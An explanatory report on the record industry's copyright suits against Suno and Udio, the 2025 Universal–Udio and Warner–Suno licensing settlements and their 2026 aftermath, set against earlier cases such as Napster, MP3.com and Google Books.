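# The Universal–Udio and Warner–Suno settlements and the path from copyright lawsuits to AI licences

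## Earlier copyright fights and how they ended, 1999 to 2015

Suno and Udio run AI models that generate whole songs, including vocals, from a short written prompt. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group, sued both firms for copying recordings to train those models. In October and November 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both firms, in return for payment and licensing partnerships. Many people compared the deals with the case of Napster, the file-sharing service that the same industry sued in 1999. The comparison fits the record business as a whole, where licensed streaming eventually took the place of piracy, but not Napster itself, which went bankrupt before its licensed service had properly opened.

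### The law behind the suits

A track carries two copyrights. One covers the sound recording and usually belongs to a record company. The other covers the composition, the song's music and words, and usually belongs to a songwriter and a music publisher. Anyone who wants to copy the track needs a licence from both owners, normally granted for payment and on conditions. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the recording copyright covers only the actual recorded sounds. A band that re-records a hit in perfect imitation of the original singer therefore does not infringe that copyright, though it still owes payment for the composition.

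US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. Judges weigh four factors, with no set formula: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the copier took; and the effect on the work's value or potential market. Under the first factor, courts have asked since a 1994 Supreme Court ruling whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or character rather than simply replacing the original. The fourth factor is partly circular, because an owner can claim lost licence fees as harm only where a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop, and each signed licence is evidence of that market.

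A copyright owner who wins can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Because damages are set per work, not per copy, copying a large catalogue once exposes a company to far higher damages than copying one song a million times. At the maximum rate, ten thousand recordings come to $1.5 billion, which few young companies could risk at trial.

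Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it a violation, separate from copyright infringement, to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD. If a measure only stops people copying a work they can already see or hear, the Act bans supplying tools to bypass it but not the bypassing itself. Damages are $200 to $2,500 for each act. Fair use may not be a defence. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about DVD-copying software, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, read the section as targeting the bypassing itself, whatever the person then does with the work. A company could therefore win on fair use and still be liable for how it got its copies.

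### Napster

Napster's software listed the MP3 files on each user's hard disk in a central directory. Other users searched the directory by file name and copied files directly from that user's computer, so Napster's servers never held any music. Eighteen record companies from the five major groups of the time (BMG, EMI, Sony, Universal and Warner) sued on 6 December 1999 (Patel, 2000). Songwriters and publishers followed in January. Because users did the copying, the labels had to show both that the users infringed copyright and that Napster was legally responsible for it. In July 2000 Marilyn Hall Patel, the federal judge in San Francisco who heard the case, ordered Napster to stop helping users trade the plaintiffs' music. The appeals court suspended her order two days later.

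While the appeal was pending, the German media group Bertelsmann, whose subsidiary BMG was suing Napster, lent Napster $50 million. CNNfn's *Napster, BMG in music pact* (2000) outlined a deal in which a subscription service would pay rights holders, Bertelsmann could take a stake in Napster, and BMG would drop its suit once the service had launched. Napster's chief executive had earlier called $4.95 a "compelling" price. One analyst told CNNfn that Napster was now in "20 percent less trouble", which proved roughly accurate, as the other four groups went on suing.

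In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, largely upheld Patel's ruling in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* The judges found that copying a song from one computer to another did not transform it, that users took whole works, and that getting for free what they would otherwise have bought counted as commercial use. On the fourth factor, the judges accepted two kinds of harm: students were buying fewer CDs, and free files made it harder for the labels to start selling downloads of their own. The second harm would have been enough on its own, since in the judges' view an owner keeps the right to develop a new market even if the existing one is unharmed. They also held that Napster was probably liable for its users' infringement, because it knew of specific infringing files and could have blocked them.

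As a fallback, Napster asked the court to set a royalty and let the service keep running. The panel rejected this as an "easy out". The decision was important because it left the labels free to refuse a licence, so a company that wanted their music had to accept their terms or do without it.

The ruling was preliminary, and the judges were careful not to condemn file sharing as a technology. Napster failed to keep identified songs off its system, as the ruling required. In June 2001 it obtained a licence from MusicNet, a joint venture of EMI, BMG and Warner. *In Re Napster, Inc. Copyright Litigation* (Patel, 2002) describes the terms. Napster could not seek individual licences from any of the five groups until March 2002, MusicNet could end the deal if Napster sought one after that, and music from other sources had to be priced separately. Patel found this troubling enough to let Napster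 investigate whether the labels had misused their copyrights and whether they owned all the recordings they were suing over.

It came too late to help. The service had shut down in July 2001, and Napster filed for bankruptcy in June 2002. By then Bertelsmann had lent it about $85 million, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Napster, Inc. Copyright Litigation* (2007). The licensed system had never fully launched, and no court ever gave a final ruling on Napster's liability.

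The labels then sued Bertelsmann over its loans to Napster, arguing that it had kept an infringing service alive so that the 40 million users would still be there when the paid version arrived. Bertelsmann agreed in 2006 to pay Universal $60 million, and in 2007 it settled with EMI for a sum that people familiar with the deal put at $50 million to $150 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Napster lawsuits near resolution*. Bertelsmann was the only music company that had tried to turn Napster into a licensed business, and even at the lowest estimate, it paid these two competitors more than it had lent Napster.

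### MP3.com

MP3.com's case has had less attention, but it much more closely resembles a lawsuit that ends in a licence. In January 2000 the San Diego company launched My.MP3.com, an online locker for people's CD collections. Customers proved they owned a CD by putting it in their computer for a few seconds, and could then stream the album from anywhere. MP3.com had bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its own servers without permission. Ten record companies sued within days.

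In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.*, Jed Rakoff (2000) readily rejected fair use. The company had copied entire creative works for profit and replayed them in another medium, which he called innovative but not transformative. MP3.com cited earlier cases that had allowed the copying of software, but Rakoff answered that those defendants had copied to develop a new product. MP3.com also argued that its service could only help CD sales. Rakoff wrote that this did not matter because a copyright owner may hold back a new market by refusing to license, or by licensing only on terms it likes. He noted that the labels had no objection in principle to licensing such companies, as long as they were paid.

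Between June and August 2000, Warner, BMG, Sony and EMI settled with MP3.com for cash and granted it licences. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *MP3.com settles with Universal for $53 million*, gave the reported price as about $20 million each. Universal went to trial instead, and in September Judge Rakoff found the infringement wilful and set damages at $25,000 per CD. Universal claimed that between 5,000 and 10,000 CDs were infringed, so damages could have reached $250 million. In November the two sides ended the case with an unopposed judgment for $53.4 million, and Universal also granted a licence.

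MP3.com's *Form 10-K* for 2000, its annual report, describes its settlements and label licences in more detail than is public for most such deals. The label licences ran for roughly three to ten years. MP3.com paid a fee whenever a customer added a recording to a locker, and after that the greater of a share of revenue and a fixed amount per stream. The settlements also had "most-favoured-nation" clauses, under which MP3.com could owe the early settlers more money.

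The major labels' licences did not cover compositions or bind other rights holders. Music publishers had sued separately, and MP3.com agreed to pay them up to $30 million, half for past use and half as an advance on royalties of a quarter of a cent per stream. Several independent labels also sued during 2000, and the company warned investors that after Rakoff's rulings it might be able to dispute only the amount of damages. It set aside a total of $170 million for legal bills and settlements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MP3.com Posts Strong Sales Growth for Quarter*.

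MP3.com's locker reopened to customers' CDs in December 2000, now with the labels' permission. Five months later Universal's parent company, Vivendi Universal, announced that it was buying MP3.com for $5 a share, about $372 million, and planned to use the company's technology for Duet, its subscription venture with Sony (Vivendi Universal, 2001). MP3.com had become licensed, but it lost its independence within a year of the first settlements. Vivendi sold the name to the technology publisher CNET in 2003, and the original site closed.

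### The licensed services

The labels' own first online services, MusicNet and Duet (renamed pressplay), sold poorly. Neither offered the full catalogue of all five label groups, and both put restrictions on downloads. Apple did better by licensing songs from all five before it opened the iTunes Store in April 2003. The store started with about 200,000 songs at 99 cents each and sold a million in the first week. Apple had no infringement suit to settle, but the Napster and MP3.com rulings had left little doubt that a shop selling whole songs needed permission.

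Users had been uploading music videos to YouTube without permission since 2005, and Universal's chief executive was saying publicly that the site owed his company money. YouTube could argue that the 1998 Act protects a host that removes infringing uploads when an owner complains, but nobody had tested how far that protection went for a site like YouTube. Warner signed a licence in September 2006. Universal and Sony BMG signed in October, on the day Google announced that it was buying YouTube for $1.65 billion. The labels took a share of advertising revenue, and YouTube promised audio fingerprinting, software that identifies a recording from its sound, so that owners could block a video or earn money from it. The three companies had also negotiated small stakes in YouTube, which the *New York Times* reported were worth up to $50 million in total once Google paid. The media company Viacom instead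 sued YouTube in 2007 and settled in 2014.

Spotify obtained licences before its public launch in Europe in October 2008, then negotiated for almost three more years before opening in the United States in July 2011. As part of the licensing deals, the big labels and Merlin, an agency for independent labels, bought shares in Spotify for next to nothing. Press reports put their combined stake at about 18 per cent. After Spotify's stock-market listing in 2018, Warner sold its shares for $504 million. Spotify's 2011 contract with Sony Music, which leaked in 2015, included an advance of up to $42.5 million, a most-favoured-nation clause and a greater-of payment formula much like the one MP3.com had accepted.

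These services did not bring a quick recovery. US recorded-music sales, measured at retail prices, peaked at $14.6 billion in 1999, fell to about $6.7 billion in 2014 and 2015, and did not pass the old peak until 2021. Adjusted for inflation, they were still well below it in 2024, when sales were $17.7 billion and the 1999 total was equivalent to about $27 billion. Piracy does not explain the whole fall, since people could also buy single songs for 99 cents instead of the whole album.

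The RIAA, the American labels' trade association, put US recorded music revenue for 2025 at a record $11.5 billion in its *Year-End Recorded Revenue Report* (2026), with more than half coming from paid subscriptions. The report was the association's first full-year report to use only wholesale values, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026), so the figure is not comparable with the $14.6 billion of 1999.

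### Google Books

Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking their authors, and the Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued in 2005. In 2008 the parties agreed to a $125 million settlement that would have let Google sell access to whole books and pass 63 per cent of the revenue to rights holders. Because the case was a class action, the settlement needed a judge's approval and would have bound almost every author who did not opt out. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in March 2011. He thought it went too far in giving Google rights over the books of people who had never agreed, and he suggested that a version covering only owners who opted in would meet many of the objections.

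The publishers settled privately with Google in 2012. The authors continued the case and lost, first before Chin in 2013 and then before the Second Circuit on 16 October 2015. The law firm Jones Day counted more than ten years of litigation in *Second Circuit Holds that Google's Searchable, Digital Google Books and Library Project* (2015). Google had copied entire books for a commercial service, just as MP3.com had copied entire CDs, but its users got a search index and short snippets, which gave them information about a book without replacing it. Pierre Leval wrote the Second Circuit's opinion; Rakoff had cited one of his articles against MP3.com fifteen years earlier. The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the appeals court had let "transformative use" override the factors in the statute, but the Court declined in 2016.

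The authors who sued Google over its book scanning and litigated to a final ruling received nothing. Google also won less than the proposed settlement would have given it, because fair use covered search and snippets but Google still needed a licence to sell whole books.

### Who survived

The two music companies that lost in court did not survive as independent businesses, and only one of them, MP3.com, got licences from all five major record groups. Apple and Spotify signed licences before launching their services, and YouTube signed before any court had ruled on its liability to the labels.

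| Service | Court ruling before the licences? | Who licensed it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Yes, a preliminary one against it (2001) | MusicNet, for a service that never fully launched | Bankrupt in 2002; an unrelated music service bought the name |
| MP3.com | Yes, liable for infringement (April 2000) | All five major groups, and publishers through a collective deal | Universal's parent bought it in 2001 |
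| iTunes Store | No | All five major groups (2003) | Survived as part of Apple |
| YouTube | No | Warner, Universal and Sony BMG (2006), later EMI | Survived under Google |
| Spotify | No | The major groups and Merlin (2008) | Survived as an independent company |
| Google Books | No ruling on fair use before the publishers' 2012 deal; Google won in 2013 and 2015 | Publishers, privately; no deal with the authors' class | Survived |

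## The lawsuits of June 2024 and the settlements of late 2025

Like Napster and MP3.com, Suno and Udio opened without licences from the major labels. Suno's founders, who had worked together at the AI company Kensho Technologies, released a test version in July 2023. A group of former Google DeepMind researchers opened Udio to the public on 10 April 2024. On either service, a user describes a song, adds lyrics if they like, and gets two tracks within seconds. By June 2024 Suno had more than 10 million users and had just raised $125 million at a valuation of about $500 million, while Udio was reportedly making ten tracks a second. Subscriptions cost up to $24 a month at Suno and $30 at Udio. Suno's paying users could put their songs on Spotify or Apple Music, where they competed with human recordings.

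Suno and Udio went without licences partly by choice. Antonio Rodriguez, a partner at Suno's early backer Matrix Partners, told Rolling Stone that he probably would not have invested if the company had started out with label deals, because he thought it needed to build the product "without the constraints". Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on 'walled gardens' in AI music* (2026) that the company first had to show that the technology existed and had a market.

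### The complaints

On 24 June 2024, labels owned by all three major record companies sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts and Udio in federal court in New York. The RIAA managed both cases. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) against Suno makes two claims, one for recordings made since 1972 and one for older recordings, which a separate statute protects. Both claims concern copying for training. According to the labels, Suno copied recordings when it scraped them from the internet, when it cleaned and converted the files, and when it processed them to set the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store the patterns it has learned. Further tuning might have required more copies. On this theory, Suno had already infringed before any user typed a prompt, and a filter added later could not undo that.

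The labels attached an illustrative sample of recordings to the Suno complaint and said they would add more. They asked for an injunction and statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work.

The labels used songs generated by the two services as evidence of what the services had been trained on. They did not claim that the songs themselves infringed their copyrights, unless evidence later showed that these contained pieces of the actual recordings. That claim would have been very hard to win, because Section 114(b) permits soundalikes. The labels' lawyers prompted each service with a hit's original lyrics, its decade and genre, and a description of the singer, then compared the result with the hit. Suno produced 29 tracks in the style of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", one of which had the distinctive rhythm of the original chorus. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) against Udio describes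 a track with the same chords as the Temptations' "My Girl" and a very similar melody and backing vocals. It also lists twelve outputs resembling Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". For one of these, the lawyers had typed the singer's name with a space after every letter, presumably to get past a filter.

The resemblance to "Johnny B. Goode" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lawyers had supplied the words and the model could have learned the tune from any of the hundreds of performers who have recorded the song. The producer tags, short and distinctive sounds that producers put on tracks as a signature, are stronger evidence. One Suno song opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt had not mentioned the name. A cover version would be unlikely to include the tag, so the model had probably learned it from the producer's own recordings.

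The labels also argued in advance against a fair use defence. They relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, under which a commercial use that shares the original's purpose is less likely to be fair. They argued that Suno's use was not transformative because it copied songs to make songs. On the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, they alleged that unlicensed training would destroy the market for licensing recordings to AI companies and that cheap machine-made tracks would flood the market for music itself.

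### The answers

The labels hardly needed their prompting tests, because Suno (2024) wrote in its answer of 1 August 2024 that it had trained its model on "tens of millions of recordings", which presumably included some of the plaintiffs'. Suno said the training data covered "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, although it had respected paywalls and passwords. Before the suit, it had called the same data confidential business information. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024), filed the same day in much the same wording, gave no number but conceded that many Universal recordings were probably in its data.

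With that largely conceded, the main dispute was over fair use. The two companies argued that nobody hears the copies made in training, and that the finished songs are lawful under section 114(b) because they contain none of the recorded sounds. They said courts had always allowed a hidden "intermediate" copy made on the way to a lawful product. They cited the Google Books ruling and *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit let a games company copy Sega's software to work out how to make games for Sega's console, even though those games competed with Sega's.

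Neither precedent fits closely. Google's search index did not replace the books, and Accolade wanted technical requirements that copyright does not protect. Suno and Udio were studying what makes recordings sound the way they do, and they sell music. The labels had no close precedent either. MP3.com lost, but it had played the labels' actual recordings to its customers, which Suno and Udio said their models did not do.

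Both companies also accused the labels of copyright misuse, a defence that stops an owner from enforcing a copyright while the misuse lasts. They estimated that the majors controlled well over 75 per cent of the recordings Americans listen to, and argued that the majors had pressed licensees to accept "no AI" terms and might have agreed through the RIAA not to deal with AI start-ups. They offered little evidence for this in August 2024 and said they would find it in discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Napster won permission to pursue a similar inquiry in 2002, but it came too late for Napster to use.

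### The stream-ripping claim

Suno's assurance about paywalls and passwords was challenged a year later. On 2 September 2025 Billboard reported on evidence from the International Confederation of Music Publishers, a trade body, that Suno had taken recordings from YouTube. On 19 September the labels filed an amended complaint alleging that Suno had obtained many, if not all, of the copyrighted recordings it used by stream ripping, which means turning audio from a streaming site into downloaded files (Music Business Worldwide, *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno*, 2025).

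YouTube shows viewers the address of a video's page but hides the address of the underlying video file with an encryption scheme called a "rolling cipher", which changes periodically. The labels alleged that Suno used code to defeat the cipher and download the files. They brought a similar claim against Udio in an amended complaint that Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026) dates to 6 October 2025. The Suno version may have been only a proposed amendment at first, since Suno (2026) gives 25 August 2026 as the filing date of the complaint it eventually answered.

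The new claim put more pressure on Suno and Udio because it rested on section 1201, so they could win on fair use and still lose. The labels asked for up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention on top of infringement damages, and suggested that Suno might have ripped millions of recordings. That month, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over how it obtained its training data, after a judge found that its training on books was fair use but its downloading from pirate libraries was not.

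Both companies asked the courts to dismiss the claim. Udio's motion of 10 October relied on section 1201's distinction between controls on access and controls on copying. Its lawyers argued that anyone can watch a YouTube video, so the cipher only prevents copying, and that the Act does not forbid users to bypass a copy control. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* (2025), the labels replied on 24 October that a measure can control both access and copying. Universal and Udio settled on 29 October.

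### Universal and Udio

Universal Music Group (2025) announced a "compensatory legal settlement" with Udio and new licences for both recordings and compositions. The word "compensatory" indicates that Udio paid for its past copying, but neither company disclosed the amount. The licences covered more than the lawsuit, which concerned only recordings. A service licensed for recordings alone would still have been open to claims from music publishers, as MP3.com was in 2000.

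The two companies planned a subscription service for 2026 that would let people customise, stream and share songs. Its model would be trained on "authorized and licensed music". According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, Sanchez wrote that users could remix favourite tracks or mash up different styles, and that artists could give permission for how their music was used. *AI Music With Major-Label Support*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that artists would be paid for the use of their work in training and again for outputs based on it.

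Until then, Udio could keep its existing product running, but only as a walled garden, where users could play and share their creations within the service but not export them. Udio also agreed to add audio fingerprinting and filtering. Under the announced terms, it did not have to withdraw the disputed model immediately.

Udio switched off downloads immediately. Its subscribers had been paying for songs they could upload to streaming services or use in their own videos, and many were furious. One wrote on Reddit that "what they've done by removing the download button is absolutely unbelievable," according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). Others said they were leaving. Sanchez offered free credits at an online meeting but did not promise to change the policy, according to The Decoder's *Udio's copyright deal with Universal Music frustrates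 users*.

Over the weekend Udio agreed to open a 48-hour window, starting on Monday 3 November, in which users could download their earlier songs, but it kept the permanent change. VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025) reported that people who did so would keep ownership of those songs and the right to use them commercially. "We hate the fact we cannot offer downloads right now," Sanchez told users.

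Musicians' groups welcomed the deal but had doubts about who would benefit. The Artist Rights Alliance called it a step towards a "legitimate AI marketplace" and asked whether session musicians, songwriters and independent artists would get enough protection, the Associated Press reported in the San Mateo Daily Journal. The two companies had published very few details of the deal. A board member of the Music Artists Coalition was "cautiously optimistic but insistent on details", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff* (2025).

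### Warner's two deals

Warner settled with Udio along similar lines on 19 November. Warner Music Group (2025) described a licensed service, due in 2026, that would cover both recordings and compositions and let subscribers make remixes, covers and new songs. Subscribers could use the voices of artists and the compositions of songwriters "who choose to participate", who would be credited and paid. Udio would keep its current service closed in the meantime.

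Six days later Warner settled with Suno on quite different terms. Suno was in a much stronger position than Udio. It had just raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion, almost five times its 2024 value, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*. Investors had agreed to that valuation while all three majors were still suing. Suno had the money to keep fighting in court, which probably helped it to keep downloads.

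Warner Music Group (2025) announced on 25 November that Suno would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. Free users would then be able to play and share their songs but not download them. Paying users would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more downloads. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner.

In its announcement, Warner promised artists and songwriters opt-in control over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions "in new AI-generated music". That list does not include sound recordings, and the promise covers the songs Suno's users make, not the data Suno trains on. A singer could therefore refuse to let users imitate their voice, but Warner did not promise in the announcement that the singer could keep their recordings out of the training data.

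| | Universal–Udio | Warner–Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | Settled, with a "compensatory" payment | Settled; the companies announced no separate payment for past copying |
| Training | New model trained on authorised and licensed music | New licensed models to replace the existing ones in 2026 |
| Outputs | Customised songs, remixes and mash-ups | New songs, including some with participating artists' voices and compositions |
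| Artist consent | Artists can give permission for how their music is used | Opt-in for names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions |
| Distribution | Walled garden, no downloads | Downloads for paying users only, with monthly caps |
| Undisclosed | Size of the payment, length, revenue split, any equity | Any payment for the past, length, revenue split, any equity, the price of Songkick |

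Suno has since told Axios that its agreements include a share of revenue for rights holders, but it declined to give the terms (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Music Business Worldwide reported hearing that Warner had also taken equity in Suno (*Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*). If so, Warner did what the labels had done with YouTube and Spotify, and it stands to gain from Suno's growth as well as from royalties.

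Sony settled with neither company, and Universal carried on its case against Suno.

### Closed or open distribution

The most important difference between the Universal–Udio and Warner–Suno deals is whether songs can leave the service. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, argued that fans should be able to play with an artist's music inside an app but not post the result on Spotify, where it would compete with that artist. Asked whether this was why Universal had no deal with Suno, he cited the litigation but hinted that it was, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over 'walled gardens'* (2026). Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, had warned staff in a New Year memo about business models that promote "AI slop" on streaming platforms.

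Universal has a financial reason to worry about AI tracks. Streaming services generally divide a pool of revenue according to what people listen to, so each play of an AI track slightly reduces everyone else's share. The danger to an artist is greatest when the track imitates them, and Udio wanted to sell this kind of song. Sanchez said that more than 90 per cent of Udio's users ask for something in the style of a favourite artist or song, and that most rights holders would accept such a product only in a highly controlled setting.

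Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer and a former Warner executive, made the opposite case in a post titled "Open studios, not walled gardens". He wrote that streaming as people know it would not exist if the industry had locked music into closed systems for the past 25 years. History only partly supports him, since Spotify offers almost everything on almost any device but doesn't let subscribers export a song as an ordinary audio file. YouTube and other sites built on users' uploads support Suno's argument better.

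Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, gave mainly commercial reasons for accepting downloads. Suno's users and revenue were growing fast, and he wanted to influence its models during that growth. One of his conditions was that a deal should reflect the value of music "on and off platform", which fits with charging users for extra downloads. He also called creation "the ultimate expression of fandom", in remarks to investors quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's revenue opportunity, $1.65bn M&A spending power, and TikTok*. He expected streaming services to include AI music-making in more expensive subscriptions.

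Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, suggested another motive, the concern that users may move to unregulated foreign services if the licensed ones are too restrictive. Udio's experience gives this some support, since its subscribers began announcing that they were leaving within days of losing downloads. The outcome mattered less to Warner than to Universal, because Warner had licensed both a closed service and an open one within a week. In May 2026 even Sanchez said that some songs might be able to leave Udio in two to five years, if artists and rights holders were comfortable with it.

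## What followed in 2026: licensed products, payments and continuing lawsuits

Suno and Udio had both promised licensed services for 2026. Suno released its new models on 9 September, but by early December there was no sign that Udio's platform had opened. The remaining lawsuits grew much larger, and the date for a fair use ruling was postponed.

### Suno's v6 models

Suno released three models: v6 and the less predictable v6-wild for paying subscribers, and v6-mini for everyone. It said it would retire all its earlier models, as it had agreed with Warner. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from the old models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The new data combined licensed music with user data, and Brody said it included nothing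 from Universal or Sony. Suno uses "user data" to mean people's preferences, not the audio they upload. The service makes two versions of each song, and Suno learns from which one the user prefers.

Suno's partners are Warner, the music company BMG, and the distributor Believe, which also runs TuneCore, a service musicians use to put their songs on streaming sites. Most of the licensed music at launch seems to have been Warner's. Brody told Axios that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and that the companies were only then adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. In 2024 Suno had described its training data as nearly every decent music file on the open internet. If Brody's account is right, Suno has since built a model it considers better using one major label's catalogue and some smaller additions.

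Outsiders cannot check this. Constantin (2026) noted in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno had not disclosed which catalogues it used, how much music they contained or how it carried out the training. Suno has also asked the court in Massachusetts to keep secret the number of audio files that the labels say it used to train its older models, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

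Suno has also capped how many songs subscribers can download each month. But under its September agreement with Believe, songs made on Suno can qualify for distribution through Believe and TuneCore to the usual streaming services. Believe had blocked the distribution of Suno-made music in April.

The AI tracks that Universal wants to keep off streaming services so far account for a much larger share of uploads than of listening. Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told investors in August that Deezer was receiving 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all its uploads, but that they made up only 1 to 3 per cent of listening. Kyncl had an interest in defending Warner's deal with Suno, but he also said that Warner was getting more streaming services to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from the royalty pool.

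The promised products built around particular artists have hardly begun. Suno still blocks requests for a known artist or song, and Brody calls opt-in products "phase two" of the partnerships. The singer Ali Gatie is already trying out the idea by letting fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno.

### Udio's unopened platform

Udio's licensed service will reportedly be called Starstruck. The American Federation of Musicians gives the fullest public description in its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), filed against two of Udio's licensors. Citing a press report from May, the union describes four modes, Cover, Reimagine, Remix and Create. Users reportedly must choose a particular artist and recording before making anything, and the result belongs to the participating rights holders. These terms are less favourable to users than the ones in November 2025,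 when those who downloaded their old songs reportedly kept ownership of them.

In July 2026 Udio adopted software that controls how its music can be played and copied, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). This fits the walled-garden plan, but the announcement gave no launch date. In September Kyncl still listed Udio among the partners whose fan services would bring in money once they launched.

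Udio has signed licensing deals with two of the three majors, Universal and Warner, and with Merlin, Believe, the publisher Kobalt and the National Music Publishers' Association, but it has no licensed product on sale. Suno has a deal with only one major, yet its product has millions of subscribers. Udio may be further behind because its product is built on recognisable songs and singers, and so depends more on individual consent. Suno could release v6 before it had any opt-in artist product ready.

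Universal has found a second partner for the same kind of service. On 10 September, the day after Suno released v6, the AI audio company ElevenLabs (2026) announced a multi-year licence from Universal and a platform where fans could remix and reinterpret tracks by participating artists. That platform was also still in development.

### Who has been paid

Suno has grown quickly. By February 2026 it had more than 2 million paying subscribers and annual recurring revenue of over $300 million, or very roughly $12.50 a month per subscriber. In June it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, more than double its valuation in the month of the Warner deal.

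Kyncl said in August that AI licences would "contribute materially" to the growth of Warner's subscription streaming revenue starting in its 2027 financial year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue*. He was referring to deals with Suno, Udio, Klay and Stability AI, but Warner's acting finance chief singled out Suno as the most important. The 2027 financial year began on 1 October 2026 and its first quarter ends on 31 December, so no published results can yet confirm the forecast.

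The sums may be modest at first. If Warner received a fifth of Suno's $300 million, an illustrative share, it would earn $60 million a year. Warner took in about $1.86 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so this would add less than 1 per cent to its annual revenue. The payments could still be material to growth, as Kyncl promised they would be.

What artists will get is less clear. In a note to staff quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, Kyncl wrote that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers, but he did not say how Warner would divide it. A streaming service can count plays of each recording, but no equivalent count exists for recordings used to train a model, so Warner must choose some other rule. Constantin expected artists to be paid only once the opt-in products arrive.

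### The musicians' union suit

The American Federation of Musicians, which represents many of the session players on the major labels' recordings, sued Universal and Warner in federal court in New York on 5 June 2026 and filed an amended complaint on 24 July. The union alleges that the two companies broke their labour contract with it, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, when they licensed recordings to Udio and, in Warner's case, also to Suno. It does not claim any copyright. Sony, which has no such licences, is not a defendant.

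The dispute is about the contract's "new use" clause, Article 21. It applies when a record company uses a recording made under the union's agreements since January 1954 "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The company must then pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had originally made the recording for the new purpose, under the union agreement that covers it. In principle, players on an album track licensed to a film would receive what they would have earned under the union's film agreement. For some uses, such as video games, the article instead sets a percentage of the licence revenue. The company must also tell the union which recordings and artists are involved, what the new use is and who holds the licence.

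The union argues that training AI models and generating songs from them is a new use, and that its agreement covers thousands of the licensed recordings. It says Universal and Warner have paid the musicians nothing for this use and have not identified any of the recordings. The union wants damages, to be set at trial, and a declaration that the companies owed the payments and the information. It also quotes the labels' 2024 complaints, in which they warned that AI songs would dilute artists' royalties.

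Universal answered that Article 21 is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. On this reading, the clause applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate for the new use. The wording gives Universal a fairly strong argument, because the formula takes the amount from a second agreement, and the union's complaint does not name one that covers AI training. The union can reply that a clause about uses the contract does not cover would be of little use if it failed whenever a use was really new. The union's demand for information looks easier to meet, since a list of recordings requires no rate, though Universal's reading could defeat that demand too.

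Warner called the suit an attempt to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". The union and the labels were already negotiating their next agreement, with AI as the central issue, so they could agree on a rate for AI training there whatever the court decided. Judge Edgardo Ramos allowed both companies to seek dismissal, with written arguments scheduled to run until 11 September.

The union's complaint is less reliable on how Udio works. It says Udio lets users market their songs on services such as Spotify, but its source is the labels' October 2025 complaint, which was filed before Udio closed downloads.

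Featured artists have a related grievance. According to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026), the majors seem to be planning to license their whole catalogues for training without consulting artists or songwriters, but would ask artists to approve voice clones and songwriters to approve remixes and mash-ups. Such a plan would explain why Warner's 2025 promise of opt-in control left out recordings used as training data.

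### Universal and Sony against Suno

After Warner left the case, Universal and Sony spent much of 2026 trying to enlarge it. Their 2024 complaint had named 560 recordings. Once they could inspect Suno's training data, they ran it through Audible Magic, an audio fingerprinting service, and found millions of matches. On 21 May they asked to add 61,026 recordings, which they called a small fraction of what they had found.

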